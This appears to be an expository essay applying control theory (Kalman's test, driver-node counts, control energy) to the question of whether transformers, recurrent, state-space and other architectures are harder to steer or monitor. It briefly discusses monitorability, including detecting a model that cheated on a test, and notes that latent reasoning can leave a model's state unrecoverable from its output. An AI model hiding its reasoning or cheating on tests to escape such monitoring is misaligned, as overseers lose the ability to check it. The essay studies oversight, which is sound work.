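# Are some learning architectures intrinsically harder to steer than others?

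## What it means to steer or monitor a learning system

Control theory, a branch of engineering and mathematics, studies how to influence systems that change over time, such as engines, aircraft and power grids. Two of its basic questions are whether some input can bring a system to a chosen state, and whether an observer can work out the system's current state from its outputs alone. Rudolf Kalman gave the theory much of its modern form in the 1960s. Researchers now ask the same questions about neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots and software agents.

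A neural network's architecture determines which computations it performs, in what order, and what it keeps from one step to the next. Training sets the weights, the numbers used in those computations, of which a large model has billions. Steering a network means changing its behaviour while it runs, through its inputs or by intervening on its internal state. Whether some architectures are harder to steer than others has no definite answer until we specify which part of the network should change, and to what.

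### State, input and output

Balancing a stick upright on the palm is a standard example, and Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control principles of complex systems*, work it through. The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that, with future inputs, fix what it does next. For the stick there are two: the horizontal position of its top, x, and the velocity of the top, v. The *input* is the position of the hand, u. The *output* is whatever an observer measures, here x alone. If the stick has length L, carries its weight at the top and leans only a little, it moves according to

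x″ = (g/L)(x − u),

where x″ is the acceleration of the top and g the strength of gravity. The top accelerates away from the hand, and the more it leans the faster it goes.

A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs takes it from any state to any other in finite time. Kalman found a test for linear systems, those in which the rate of change is a weighted sum of the state variables and the inputs. If A is the matrix of weights on the N state variables and B is the matrix of weights on the inputs, the system is controllable exactly when B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B together contain N linearly independent columns. For the stick, B is the column (0, −g/L) and AB is (−g/L, 0). These point in different directions, so the stick is controllable. The hand acts on the velocity directly and on the position through the velocity.

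A system is *observable* if an observer can work out its internal state from its outputs over time. A single measurement of x doesn't show the stick's velocity, but measurements a moment apart do, so the stick is observable as well.

The *reachable set* is every state that the allowed inputs can bring the system to from a given starting point. If the arm extends only a distance U to either side, the quantity z = x + v√(L/g), which combines lean and velocity, grows at the rate √(g/L)(z − u). Once z is larger than U, it keeps growing wherever the hand moves, and the stick falls. With an arm of unlimited length, the same stick is fully controllable. Whether a system can be steered therefore depends on the permitted inputs as well as on the system itself. For most users of a language model, the permitted inputs are whatever they can type.

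### The whole state or only the output

If a second stick of the same length is balanced on the same palm, both tops obey the equation above with the same u, and subtracting one equation from the other eliminates u. The gap between the tops, d, follows d″ = (g/L)d, and the hand cannot affect it, so the pair is not controllable. The midpoint between the tops still obeys the equation for a single stick, so the hand can bring it anywhere, which is enough control for someone who cares only about the midpoint. However, an observer who sees only the midpoint learns nothing about the gap. Liu and Barabási show the same effect in a network where one central node feeds two others, which respond in lockstep to any signal from the centre. Adding another driver node, one that receives its own outside signal, solves the problem.

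People who oversee a language model usually want to control its output, for instance to get a polite reply or a program without a security hole, rather than set each of its internal numbers. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines control of a dialogue in terms of outputs. A readout function turns each reply into a measured value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. The model is controllable on a range of values if the inputs can produce every value in that range from every starting prompt. Because prompts are strings of discrete symbols, they can produce only countably many values, too few to fill a continuous scale. *GenCtrl* therefore counts a target as reached when the measured value comes within a chosen margin of it, such as 0.05.

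Being able to control a system's output does not mean being able to control its state, as the example of the two sticks shows. Control of the state does not guarantee control of the output either, because there may be no state in which the readout takes the desired value.

Monitoring has the same two levels. Full observability would let an overseer recover every internal number. *Monitorability* is a more modest property, the degree to which an overseer can infer relevant facts about a model's behavior from what they can read of the model. For example, an overseer might be able to establish whether the model cheated on a test while knowing almost nothing else about its internal state.

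### Four axes, four states

A language model's state is less obvious than the stick's. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. It passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and the intermediate results are its *activations*. It uses the last layer's output to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes four nested processes here, each with its own state.

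| Axis | One step | State |
|---|---|---|
| Token | moving one position along the text | the vector at that position, with what the layer retains from earlier ones |
| Depth | passing through one layer | the activations at all positions |
| Generation | adding a token, or revising a draft once | the text or draft so far |
| Interaction | one exchange with a user, a tool or a robot's surroundings | the whole context so far |

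In the worked example, a user books a flight in a conversation with two exchanges. One short reply takes eleven runs through the stack, and each run carries the activations through every layer to produce one token. A step on an outer axis is complete only after all the steps inside it are complete.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, distinguishes similar timescales, with calls to outside tools as the slowest, and objects that control-theoretic work on language models routinely treats the passage through the layers and the generation of text as one process. The passage through the layers is deterministic and stops after a fixed number of steps, whereas generation normally involves random sampling and has no built-in end. A theorem about where activations settle after very many layers therefore doesn't establish where a text settles after very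 many words.

Whether a model is observable depends heavily on what is chosen as its state. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, defined the state as the window of the last c tokens the model receives as input. The model is then observable almost by definition, because after c steps the window contains only tokens the model has produced, and anyone who reads the output has the whole state. If the prompt is visible too, they have it from the start. Liu and colleagues concede that such a state is merely a copy of the data.

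Even this transparency disappears when the provider places a hidden instruction, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text. Liu and colleagues tried 100 hidden prompts of one token each and compared the outputs over up to 100 tokens. The largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text made up about 35% of the total in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B, two older open models. The long system prompts of commercial products probably leave more traces than a single token does, so these percentages should not be generalized far. But regardless of the prompt's length, the text reveals the state only if the whole state passes through the text.

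### How architectures carry information forward

In a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes and stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value. For a new token it also computes a third vector, the query, compares it with all the stored keys, and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. This operation is called attention, and the stored keys and values are called the key-value cache. Pakniyat proved that the cache is an exact internal state, meaning that the cache and the next token together determine the next set of probabilities and the next cache, just as if the model had processed the full text again. The proof relies on the fact that earlier positions receive no information from later ones, so new text never changes an old entry. But the cache grows with every token, by 18,432 numbers in GPT-2-small, which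 has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

A *recurrent network* keeps a hidden state, which is a vector of fixed size. At each token, it computes a new state from the old state and the token using a nonlinear rule, then overwrites the old state. Whatever the network retains of a long text has to fit into that vector.

A *state-space model* also has a state of fixed size but updates it by a linear rule. In Mamba-2, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, present it, the rule is

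hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ,

where hₜ is the state, xₜ the input and αₜ a number between 0 and 1 that governs how fast the old state fades. This looks like the kind of system for which Kalman devised the test, but the resemblance goes only so far. The model computes αₜ, γₜ and Bₜ from the current token, so the rule is linear in the state without being linear in the input, and the layers around it are nonlinear. The form of the rule also limits what the state can track. On synthetic arithmetic tasks Mamba-2 did no better than guessing, while Mamba-3, whose state in effect uses complex numbers and so can rotate as well as fade, solved them almost perfectly.

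Growing and fixed memory differ in how they store past tokens, as well as in the resources they use. *Transformer-FSQ* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, points out that a fixed-size state does not preserve past tokens as items that the model can address individually. An overseer who wants to remove one sentence from a model's memory can find its entries in a transformer's cache, though later entries will already have absorbed some of its content. A recurrent state has no such entries. Large hybrids such as Nemotron-H and Kimi K3 alternate recurrent layers with full attention, so they have both kinds of memory. Amo Alonso and Pavone make the difference between attention and state-space layers precise with a common formula, in which standard attention, written as a recurrence, would need a state of infinite dimension.

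A *mixture-of-experts model* has many versions of the block that processes each token separately. These versions, called experts, have different weights, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Information still moves between tokens by attention or recurrence, but a slight change in the activations can alter which weights act on a token.

A *diffusion language model* starts with a full-length draft of noise or blanks and revises it over several passes. The draft carries information from one pass to the next. Because each pass processes every position in the draft, early words can depend on later ones, which is impossible in a model that writes strictly from left to right.

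Models with *recurrent depth* run the same layers several times before they emit a token, so the activations become a state in a loop of their own. An ordinary model can write out a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning in words, before it answers. In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds a vector of activations back into itself in place of a word. Liu and colleagues proved that there are models that feed back continuous vectors instead of tokens and whose state no observer can recover from the output. Their theorem does not establish that this is true of every latent reasoner. A design's opaque serial depth, which is how much computation it runs between readable steps, is a separate matter.

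### What an overseer can change and what an overseer can read

An overseer can steer a running model mainly through its prompt, including any examples or corrections added in later turns, or through its activations. *Activation steering* adds a vector to the activations, or rescales them, at one or more layers. Whoever operates the model can also change the rule that picks the next token. To monitor the model, an overseer can read its activations and its text, including the chain of thought where the provider shows it. An outsider with a chat window has only the prompt and the text. Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this to output feedback in engineering, where the controller receives a measurement but not the internal state, and they regard the interaction axis as the hardest of the four to govern for that reason.

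A single intervention can act along more than one axis. A vector added at layer 10 acts first along the depth axis, within a single run, but it also changes the keys and values that the layers above store for that position, so it affects later tokens too. The prompt can be treated as the starting state or as an input that arrives afterwards, and Pakniyat faults earlier work on prompting for switching between the two. The reachable set depends on the starting state, so a claim about what prompts can reach is unclear unless we know which words belong to that state.

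A monitor can learn more from a model's activations than from its text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different input texts produce different activations in a transformer, and presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact input from them. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two inputs had the same activations. Activations therefore preserve all the information in the input. Working out what the model is doing with that information is a different and harder task, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

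Retraining is not a handle in this sense, because it changes the weights and so replaces the system with a different one.

### Three meanings of "harder"

One architecture can be harder to steer than another in three senses, and every result in the later sections falls under one of them. Steering may be impossible because no permitted input achieves the target. It may be possible, but only with a large input, many steps or damage to the rest of the system's behaviour. Or it may be difficult with the tools now known, while nothing rules out an easier method that nobody has found.

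The two sticks can illustrate all of these. If their lengths are equal, no movement of the hand can affect the gap between them, however skilled the juggler. If one stick is slightly longer, the pair becomes controllable, but the hand acts on the gap only through the small difference between the two values of g/L, and the movements required grow without limit as the lengths approach each other. If the lengths are very different, the required movements are moderate, though most people will still drop both sticks because of their own limitations.

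Showing that control is impossible requires a proof, which holds only for the inputs and target it assumes. A failed search for a prompt or steering vector shows only that control is difficult with the method tried. In large systems, even testing for controllability can be infeasible. Liu and Barabási note that no scalable algorithm computes the rank in Kalman's criterion for a large network, and that rounding errors and small uncertainties in the weights can make the result unreliable.

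Some impossibility results also apply across architectures, so they cannot show which is harder to steer. GPT-2-small, for example, accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A full key-value cache, however, is a point in a continuous space of almost 19 million dimensions. No set of prompts can reach every point of that space, so the model is not controllable by prompt in the strict sense. The same argument applies to recurrent networks and state-space models, which also take tokens as input. Any differences between architectures must lie in which outputs the inputs can produce, how much effort this takes, or what happens when the overseer works on the activations directly.

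## How wiring sets the number of inputs and sensors needed

One branch of control theory separates a system's wiring from the strengths of its connections, much as a neural network's architecture is separate from its trained weights. In this theory, the wiring alone determines how many separate input signals are needed to steer the system to any chosen state. The results concern linear systems, so they apply to neural networks only approximately.

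The standard form is

x′ = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of N nodes and x′ is its rate of change. The entry aᵢⱼ of the matrix A is how strongly node j acts on node i, or zero if there is no connection from j to i. The vector u lists the outside signals, and the matrix B shows which nodes each signal enters and how strongly.

### From the rank test to the wiring diagram

The columns in Kalman's test, B, AB, A²B, …, Aᴺ⁻¹B, trace how a signal spreads through the network. A signal first pushes the state in the directions listed in B. The connections then pass the push on in the directions AB, those nodes pass it on again in the directions A²B, and so forth. In exact terms, a system that starts at zero reaches

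x(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(A(t−τ)) B u(τ) dτ,

and expanding the exponential as a series turns the integral into a weighted sum of those columns. Powers of A beyond N−1 add no new directions, because each is a combination of the lower ones. If the columns span fewer than N dimensions, no signal can take the state out of the subspace they do span.

In the earlier network, a central node (node 1) feeds nodes 2 and 3. Suppose the only signal enters at node 1 with strength b. Then B is (b, 0, 0), AB is (0, a₂₁b, a₃₁b) and A²B is zero. Only two of these three columns are independent, so the signal cannot control all three nodes independently. It can move nodes 2 and 3 only in the fixed proportion a₂₁ to a₃₁.

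This test requires every connection strength, and nobody knows them all for a gene network or a food web. As Liu and Barabási recount, C.-T. Lin avoided this problem in 1974 by replacing the numbers in A and B with a pattern in which each entry is either fixed at zero or free to take any value. A system is *structurally controllable* if some choice of the free values passes Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost all the others do too, because the choices that fail have to satisfy an exact equation, and a tiny change in one strength breaks it. For example, the two sticks on one palm are impossible to control only if their lengths are exactly equal.

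Whoever runs a language model knows its weights, but Lin's method is still useful there because it isolates what the architecture contributes. A property that holds for almost all weights should also hold for the trained ones, unless training produces one of the exceptions, which can happen because training does not pick weights at random.

Lin proved that a wiring diagram can fail in only two ways. A node may be inaccessible, meaning no path leads to it from any signal. Or the diagram may contain a dilation, a group of nodes that outnumbers the nodes and signals feeding it. Nodes 2 and 3 in the example form a dilation, because only node 1 feeds them.

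### Counting driver nodes

Lin's theorem can check whether a given set of inputs is enough, but it doesn't find the smallest such set. Trying every set of nodes in a network of N nodes would take up to 2ᴺ − 1 tests, which is too many to run even for a hundred nodes. In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed in *Controllability of complex networks* that the smallest set can be found directly by solving a standard problem in graph theory, finding a *maximum matching*. This is the largest set of connections in which no two share a starting node or an ending node. A node is matched if one of the chosen connections ends at it.

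The chosen connections give each node at most one way in and one way out, so they form separate paths and closed cycles. Every path begins at an unmatched node. If each unmatched node receives its own signal, and each cycle also receives one of these signals, every node is accessible. Each node also has its own source, which is an outside signal for an unmatched node and the preceding node on the path or cycle for any other. No group of nodes can outnumber its sources, so there is no dilation. By Lin's theorem, the network is therefore structurally controllable.

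Fewer signals will not do. Suppose that M signals suffice. There is then no dilation, and Hall's marriage theorem, a classic result about pairing, lets us assign every node a different source from among the nodes and signals that feed it. At most M of these sources are signals. The other assignments, at least N − M of them, are connections between nodes, and they form a matching. So N − M cannot exceed the size of the maximum matching, |M*|. A network in which every node is matched still needs one signal to set it moving, which gives the *minimum inputs theorem*:

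N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1),

where N_D is the number of driver nodes.

In a chain of four nodes, all three connections can belong to the matching. Only the first node is unmatched, and one signal there controls the whole chain. In a star whose centre feeds three leaves, all three connections start at the centre, so the matching can contain only one of them. Three of the four nodes, the centre and any two leaves, need their own signals. A computer can find a maximum matching in about √N × L steps for a network with N nodes and L connections, which is practical for networks with hundreds of thousands of nodes.

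The theorem gives the minimum number of independent signals when one signal may enter at several nodes. *Minimal Driver Nodes for Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems* (Doostmohammadian, 2019) considers the case in which each signal may enter at only one node. The minimum can then be higher, because a separate cycle that no path reaches needs its own signal.

### What the counts look like in real networks

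Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the theorem to several dozen real networks. Gene regulatory networks were among the hardest to control, with drivers making up 75% to 97% of their nodes. Networks of contacts inside organizations were the easiest. One such network, at a manufacturing company, had 77 people and 2,228 connections but needed only one driver. The researchers had expected roughly the opposite, since gene networks exist to regulate cells and people tend to resist control.

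To find out which feature of the wiring mattered, they shuffled each network in two ways. The first shuffle kept only the total numbers of nodes and connections. The second also kept every node's *degree*, meaning how many connections enter it and how many leave it, but changed which nodes were connected. The nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, with 297 neurons, needs about 49 drivers. The first shuffle reduced this to about one, and the second to about 29. Across all the networks, the driver count after the second shuffle stayed close to the original, and they concluded that the distribution of degrees largely determines controllability.

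That conclusion fits best when the comparison covers the full range of their counts, which spans six orders of magnitude. For an individual network, the real count and the count after shuffling can differ widely. In the network of users of the website Slashdot, 4.5% of nodes were drivers, compared with 27.8% after the shuffle that preserved degrees. Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza (2019), in *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence*, built networks with the most and the fewest drivers that a given list of degrees allows. In one small example with ten nodes and eleven connections, the number of drivers ranged from two to four. The number of nodes with no incoming connections, or with no outgoing ones, sets the minimum, while hubs, the nodes with very many connections, strongly affect the maximum.

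In these models, sparse networks with unevenly distributed connections need the most drivers. In a large random network whose nodes have k connections on average, counting both directions, the fraction of drivers falls roughly as e^(−k/2). With ten connections per node, that is about 0.7%. The fraction falls more slowly in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many connections and most nodes have few. If the number of nodes with a given number of connections falls as the inverse cube of that number, the formula becomes e^(−k/4), which gives about 8% at the same density.

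In *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree…*, Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi (2014) traced much of this effect to the poorly connected nodes rather than to the hubs. A node with a single incoming connection can be matched only through that connection, so if two such nodes share a source, only one of them can be matched. When every node in a large random network has at least three incoming and three outgoing connections, there are enough alternatives that the fraction of drivers goes to zero, however uneven the degrees are. In a simulated network of 10,000 nodes, adding 12% more connections at the poorly connected nodes halved the number of drivers.

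Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that driver nodes, where the signals are applied, tend not to be hubs. A matched node needs no signal, and each incoming connection gives a node another chance to be matched. Outgoing connections don't help the node itself get matched, and a hub can match only one of its targets, however many it has. *Controlling networks*, a page of abstracts from Barabási's laboratory, also reports that a node's chance of being a driver falls as its incoming connections increase and is unaffected by its outgoing ones. However, a network usually has many minimum sets of drivers. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2014), in *Structural Controllability of Complex Networks Based on Preferential Matching*, found sets made up of nodes with medium and high degrees, so control does not require avoiding hubs, even though the sets found by earlier searches tended to avoid them.

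These counts assume that connection strengths vary independently. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2013) dropped that assumption in *Exact Controllability of Complex Networks* and worked with the actual numbers in A. An eigenvector of A is a direction along which the undisturbed system only grows or shrinks, at a rate given by its eigenvalue. If several independent eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, one signal cannot move the state along each of them separately. The minimum number of signals is therefore the largest number of independent eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. For a sparse network with few self-loops, that number is N minus the rank of A, or 1 if the rank is N.

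This *exact controllability* agrees with the matching when connection strengths are random, but can differ sharply when they are equal. If every node connects to every other in both directions with the same strength, the network needs N − 1 signals, even though no network could be denser. Random strengths remove this difficulty, so dense wiring makes a network easy to control only if the connections differ in strength.

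### Sensors

The same mathematics can be used to find how many measurements an observer needs. Let the measurements be y = Cx, where C specifies which nodes they read. For linear systems, observability is the dual of controllability. Liu and Barabási explain that an observer can recover a network's state from certain nodes exactly when signals at those nodes would control the network with every arrow reversed.

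Reversing the arrows does not change the size of the maximum matching, because two connections that shared a starting node now share an ending node. The minimum number of sensors therefore equals the minimum number of drivers, though they go in different places. A chain needs its signal at the first node and its sensor at the last. The star with three leaves needs sensors on all three leaves. The rate at which any leaf changes then reveals the state of the centre.

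Liu and Barabási also describe a minimum sensor requirement that holds for nonlinear systems. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable that appears in its equation, and variables that can reach one another along the arrows form a group. Any group with no arrows coming in from outside must contain at least one sensor, because no variable outside the group carries information about it. This requirement is necessary but not always sufficient.

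### A layered network

Most neural networks consist of layers. If every node in a layer feeds every node in the next, and there are no other connections, the matching between two consecutive layers can contain as many connections as the narrower layer has nodes. All the nodes in the first layer remain unmatched, as do the surplus nodes wherever a layer is wider than the one before it. The number of drivers is therefore the width of the first layer plus every increase in width from one layer to the next.

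For widths 4, 2 and 4, the matching has 2 + 2 = 4 connections, which leaves 10 − 4 = 6 drivers, all four nodes in the first layer and two in the last. The method of Yuan and colleagues also gives six, because the rank of A is 4. If all the connections had equal strength, the rank would drop to 2 and the network would need eight signals.

The narrow middle layer limits both control and observation. Signals that enter only at the first layer can set its four nodes and the two in the middle, but they reach only two of the four dimensions of the last layer, because its nodes all depend on the same two numbers. Likewise, someone who watches only the last layer can work out the middle layer but only two of the four dimensions of the first, because the middle layer discards the other two.

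Sparse wiring explains little of this. A network with layers of 400, 200 and 400 nodes has 80,000 connections between each connected pair of layers, and it still needs 600 drivers. The result of Menichetti and colleagues does not apply, because a layered network is far from random and its first layer has no incoming connections. The nodes' degrees also explain only part of the count. In the small example, the ten nodes could keep the same numbers of incoming and outgoing connections and need only four drivers if some connections ran directly from the first layer to the last and the middle nodes connected to themselves and each other.

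Connections that skip a layer are common in real architectures. If we add a full set of them from the first layer to the last, the example needs only four drivers instead of six, because the last layer no longer depends on the middle one alone. All four are in the first layer.

The formula gives large numbers for a language model. GPT-2-small has twelve blocks that process each token separately, each expanding a vector of 768 numbers to 3,072 and then shrinking it back. For one token position, ignoring attention, the formula gives 768 + 12 × 2,304 = 28,416 drivers. Skip connections around the blocks do not reduce this number, because they bypass the wide layers without feeding them.

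This large number is a poor measure of how hard GPT-2 is to steer, because nobody needs to set all the hidden units separately. Gao, Liu and colleagues showed in *Target control of complex networks* (2014) that the number of drivers needed for full control overestimates the number needed to control a chosen set of target nodes. In the 4–2–4 network, two signals can set the whole last layer if each enters both the middle and the last layer. Each signal then affects the last layer once directly and once after a delay, and the controller can adjust the two effects separately by varying the signals over time.

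*Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) proved that in a network without loops, a single node's layer determines how many dimensions it can control. A first-layer node in the example controls only three, one in each layer, however wide the layers are.

### The self-loop objection

The 2011 counts assume that a node with no entry aᵢᵢ in the equation above keeps its value when nothing acts on it. Real nodes rarely do, because proteins break down, neurons return to their resting level, and animals die. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) therefore adds a term −pᵢxᵢ to each node's equation, so that the node's state fades at its own rate pᵢ. In the wiring diagram this term is a self-loop, a connection from the node to itself.

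The self-loops alone form a matching that covers every node. The minimum inputs theorem therefore implies that any network of this type needs just one signal, whatever the rest of its wiring.

One signal can control two unconnected nodes if they fade at different rates. Let x₁′ = −px₁ + u and x₂′ = −qx₂ + u. Then B is (1, 1) and AB is (−p, −q), and these columns are independent whenever p and q differ. The node that fades faster depends more on the recent signal and less on the earlier signal, so a controller can set each node to any value by choosing what to send early and what to send late. Cowan and colleagues start their proof for larger networks from the same case. They set all connections between nodes to zero, give each node a different rate and wire one signal to all of them. The network passes Kalman's test with these values, and Lin's theorem extends the result to almost all other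 values.

The signal only needs to enter a set of nodes from which all the others can be reached. In the 4–2–4 network, that set is the whole first layer, because no other nodes feed into it. One signal wired to all four nodes in that layer can control all ten nodes in the network. If each signal could enter only one node, the network would need four signals.

The same layered network now needs one signal instead of six. In their later review, Liu and Barabási accept this result but question whether the rates are independent. If every node has a self-loop of the same strength w, replacing A with A + wI leaves the rank in Kalman's test unchanged, so the network needs as many signals as it did with no self-loops. If some nodes have a self-loop of one strength and the rest have none, the number of drivers is lowest when half the nodes are in each group and rises as the split becomes more uneven.

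In one intermediate case, all nodes in a layer fade at the same rate, but each layer has a different rate. The largest number of independent eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue in the 4–2–4 network is then four, so four signals suffice, though two of them must also enter the last layer. The following table collects the results, with connection strengths between layers varying independently in every row except the second.

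| Assumption about the 4–2–4 network | Signals needed |
|---|---|
| No self-loops | 6 |
| No self-loops, all connections equally strong | 8 |
| The same self-loop on every node | 6 |
| One self-loop strength for each layer | 4 |
| A different self-loop on every node | 1 |

Every row has the same connections between layers. The rows differ in what they assume about connection strengths and internal dynamics, which a drawing of the layers would leave out. Another modelling choice can reverse the conclusion about hubs. In a model that Liu and Barabási review, the state variables sit on the connections, and a node can send a different message along each one. Drivers in that model tend to be hubs with many outgoing connections, and uneven networks need fewer drivers than even ones.

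The state-space model Mamba-2 shrinks every coordinate of its state by the same factor αₜ and adds each input along a direction Bₜ. If αₜ and Bₜ never changed, B, αB, α²B and so on would all point in the same direction, so a single input channel could move the state only along one line, however large the state was. Mamba-2 avoids this by computing a new Bₜ for every token, so different tokens can push the state in different directions.

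Cowan and colleagues called the conclusion that one signal is enough neither reasonable nor practical, and took it as evidence against applying structural controllability in this way. Staying in a state can also take more signals than reaching it. To hold several quantities at chosen constant values, a controller needs at least as many independent signals as there are quantities. One signal could bring the ten nodes to any combination of values for a moment, but could then hold only one quantity fixed. Cowan and colleagues also argue that, since almost every system is formally controllable, engineers should ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that controlling it would take excessively large inputs. Calculating the size of those inputs requires the connection strengths as well as the wiring diagram.

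They concede that the earlier model, in which nodes keep their values, may be reasonable if the controller acts much faster than the nodes fade. But structural controllability can't represent slow fading, because it distinguishes only between zero and nonzero. *Q: Is Control controlled by its need to control?* (2011), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, concluded that ignoring the network leads to mistakes, but that knowing only the network does not tell us enough to be useful. That seems right for comparing architectures, because a driver count can depend as much on details that no wiring diagram shows as on the wiring itself.

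### Why a forward pass fits only loosely

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from its input to its output. The most basic difficulty with treating it as a system of the form x′ = Ax + Bu is that the theorems assume signals keep arriving while the system runs. Under that assumption, signals at the first layer alone can reach eight of the 4–2–4 network's ten dimensions, because the first layer can take new values after the old ones have passed to later layers. In a forward pass, the first layer receives its values only once, and those four numbers determine all later activations. The ten activations can therefore vary in at most four independent ways, even with skip connections. An overseer who wants to vary them in more ways has to intervene at later layers during the run.

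Self-loops don't fit a forward pass either, because each unit computes its value once and has no earlier value to decay from. If we treat depth as time and the vector at the current layer as the state, a transformer does have self-loops, because each block adds its result to the vector it received and so carries every coordinate's old value forward with a weight of exactly 1. These self-loops all have the same strength, so they would not change the number of inputs needed if A were fixed. But each layer has its own weights, so A changes at every step, and the minimum inputs theorem does not cover that case. Recurrent networks are a better fit because they apply the same rule at every step and receive new input as they go.

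The weights also violate the assumption that connection strengths vary independently. A transformer applies the same weight matrices at every position in the text, and repeated copies of a subsystem make eigenvalues coincide. Attention computes the strengths of the connections between positions from the activations, so they change with the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, even the wiring in use changes from token to token. Finally, a ranking of networks by their linear driver counts can fail when the units are nonlinear, as they are here.

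Most of these objections don't apply to the limit set by a narrow layer. If four activations depend only on two numbers, they can cover at most a two-dimensional surface in their four-dimensional space. This is true for the linear rule and for the nonlinear functions in common use, whatever the weights. But the limit requires all information to pass through the narrow layer, and a transformer's skip connections carry a vector of constant width past every block. The limit still applies inside GPT-2's wide layers, where 3,072 activations depend on 768 numbers. Changing the block's input can't set all 3,072 independently, but editing the activations directly can.

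## How much effort control takes once it is possible

Kalman's test establishes that some input can bring a system to the target, but that input may be larger than any real device can deliver. Engineers usually measure the input's size by the *control energy*, the squared input signal summed over time. In a simple electrical circuit, this is proportional to the energy lost as heat. Other systems may need a different measure, and Liu and Barabási give the example of a rocket, which burns fuel in proportion to its thrust rather than its thrust squared.

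### The controllability Gramian

Suppose that time runs in steps and the system follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). The *controllability Gramian* is the matrix

W = BBᵀ + (AB)(AB)ᵀ + (A²B)(A²B)ᵀ + …,

with one term for each step the controller has. The raised T exchanges rows and columns. W contains the same columns as Kalman's test, but their lengths now matter as well as their directions. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give the least energy that takes the system from rest to a state x as

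E = xᵀW⁻¹x.

To see why, let C be the matrix with columns B, AB, A²B and so on, and let u be the list of inputs at all steps, latest first. The system ends at Cu. Many lists lead to the same x, and the one with the smallest sum of squares is CᵀW⁻¹x. Because W = CCᵀ, its squares add up to xᵀW⁻¹x.

Moving the state by 1 along an eigenvector of W takes effort equal to 1 divided by the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue therefore determines how much effort the hardest target at distance 1 takes to reach. If that eigenvalue is zero, no input reaches the target and the system fails Kalman's test. A system whose smallest eigenvalue is tiny but positive passes the test, even though reaching that target takes enormous effort.

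In a chain of nodes, the energy needed to set a node can grow quickly with its distance from the input. The signal enters at the first node, and at each step every node passes its value, multiplied by ε, to the next and keeps nothing. To set the second node to 1, the controller sends a pulse of 1/ε into the first node, which takes energy 1/ε², and waits one step. Each further link multiplies the energy by another 1/ε², so setting node k to 1 takes 1/ε²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. With ε = 0.1, the second node takes 100 units of energy, the third 10,000 and the fourth 1,000,000.

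| Node to set to 1 | Pulse needed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The chain passes Kalman's test for every link strength ε except zero. But even with links of strength 1/2, the case Pasqualetti and colleagues work out, moving the last node of a 20-node chain by one unit takes a control energy of about 275 billion. Estimation has the same problem. If the only sensor is on the tenth node and ε is 0.1, the first node's starting value is multiplied by 10⁻⁹ by the time it reaches the sensor, so recovering that value multiplies any sensor error by a billion.

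Control can take a lot of energy even without weak links. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, examine a chain in continuous time whose links all have strength 1. Each node accumulates the value of the node before it, so the nodes respond to a signal in similar ways and are hard to set independently. Suppose the controller must bring the last node to 1 and all the others back to 0 within one unit of time. Their formula for W gives an energy of 12 for two nodes, 720 for three and 100,800 for four. With half the time, the four-node chain needs 128 times as much energy.

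### What more time and more drivers buy

Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling complex networks*, calculated how the energy needed to bring a disturbed network back to rest depends on the time allowed, T, when one node receives the signal. They considered networks whose connections run both ways. For short times, the energy falls as 1/T in the direction that needs the least energy, whatever the network. It falls much faster in the direction that needs the most. In a simulated network of 20 nodes, the energy in that direction fell roughly as 1/T³⁶, so doubling the time would cut it by a factor of about 70 billion. Eventually extra time stops reducing the energy, unless the network returns to rest by itself from every direction. Moving such a network away from rest always takes at least a fixed amount of energy, however long the controller has, because the network tends to return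 to rest.

Yan and colleagues also found that networks with hubs took much more effort to control in the worst case than random networks did. They attribute this to hubs making the nodes around them more alike, because similar nodes take large inputs to move independently. The two sticks of almost equal length are hard to move independently for the same reason.

Sun and Motter tested whether a computer could find inputs that steer a network to a target state. They generated random networks, typically of 100 nodes with ten connections each, and gave every node a self-loop of random strength, so that one driver node was enough to pass Kalman's test. They then chose drivers at random, calculated the minimum-energy input, and counted a run as successful if the calculated final state lay within 10⁻⁶ of the target. With few drivers the calculation always failed. The success rate rose abruptly to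 nearly 100% once about 20% of the nodes were drivers, so in practice a 100-node network needed about twenty drivers instead of one. The rise was sharper in larger networks, and choosing the best-connected or the worst-connected nodes as drivers made almost no difference.

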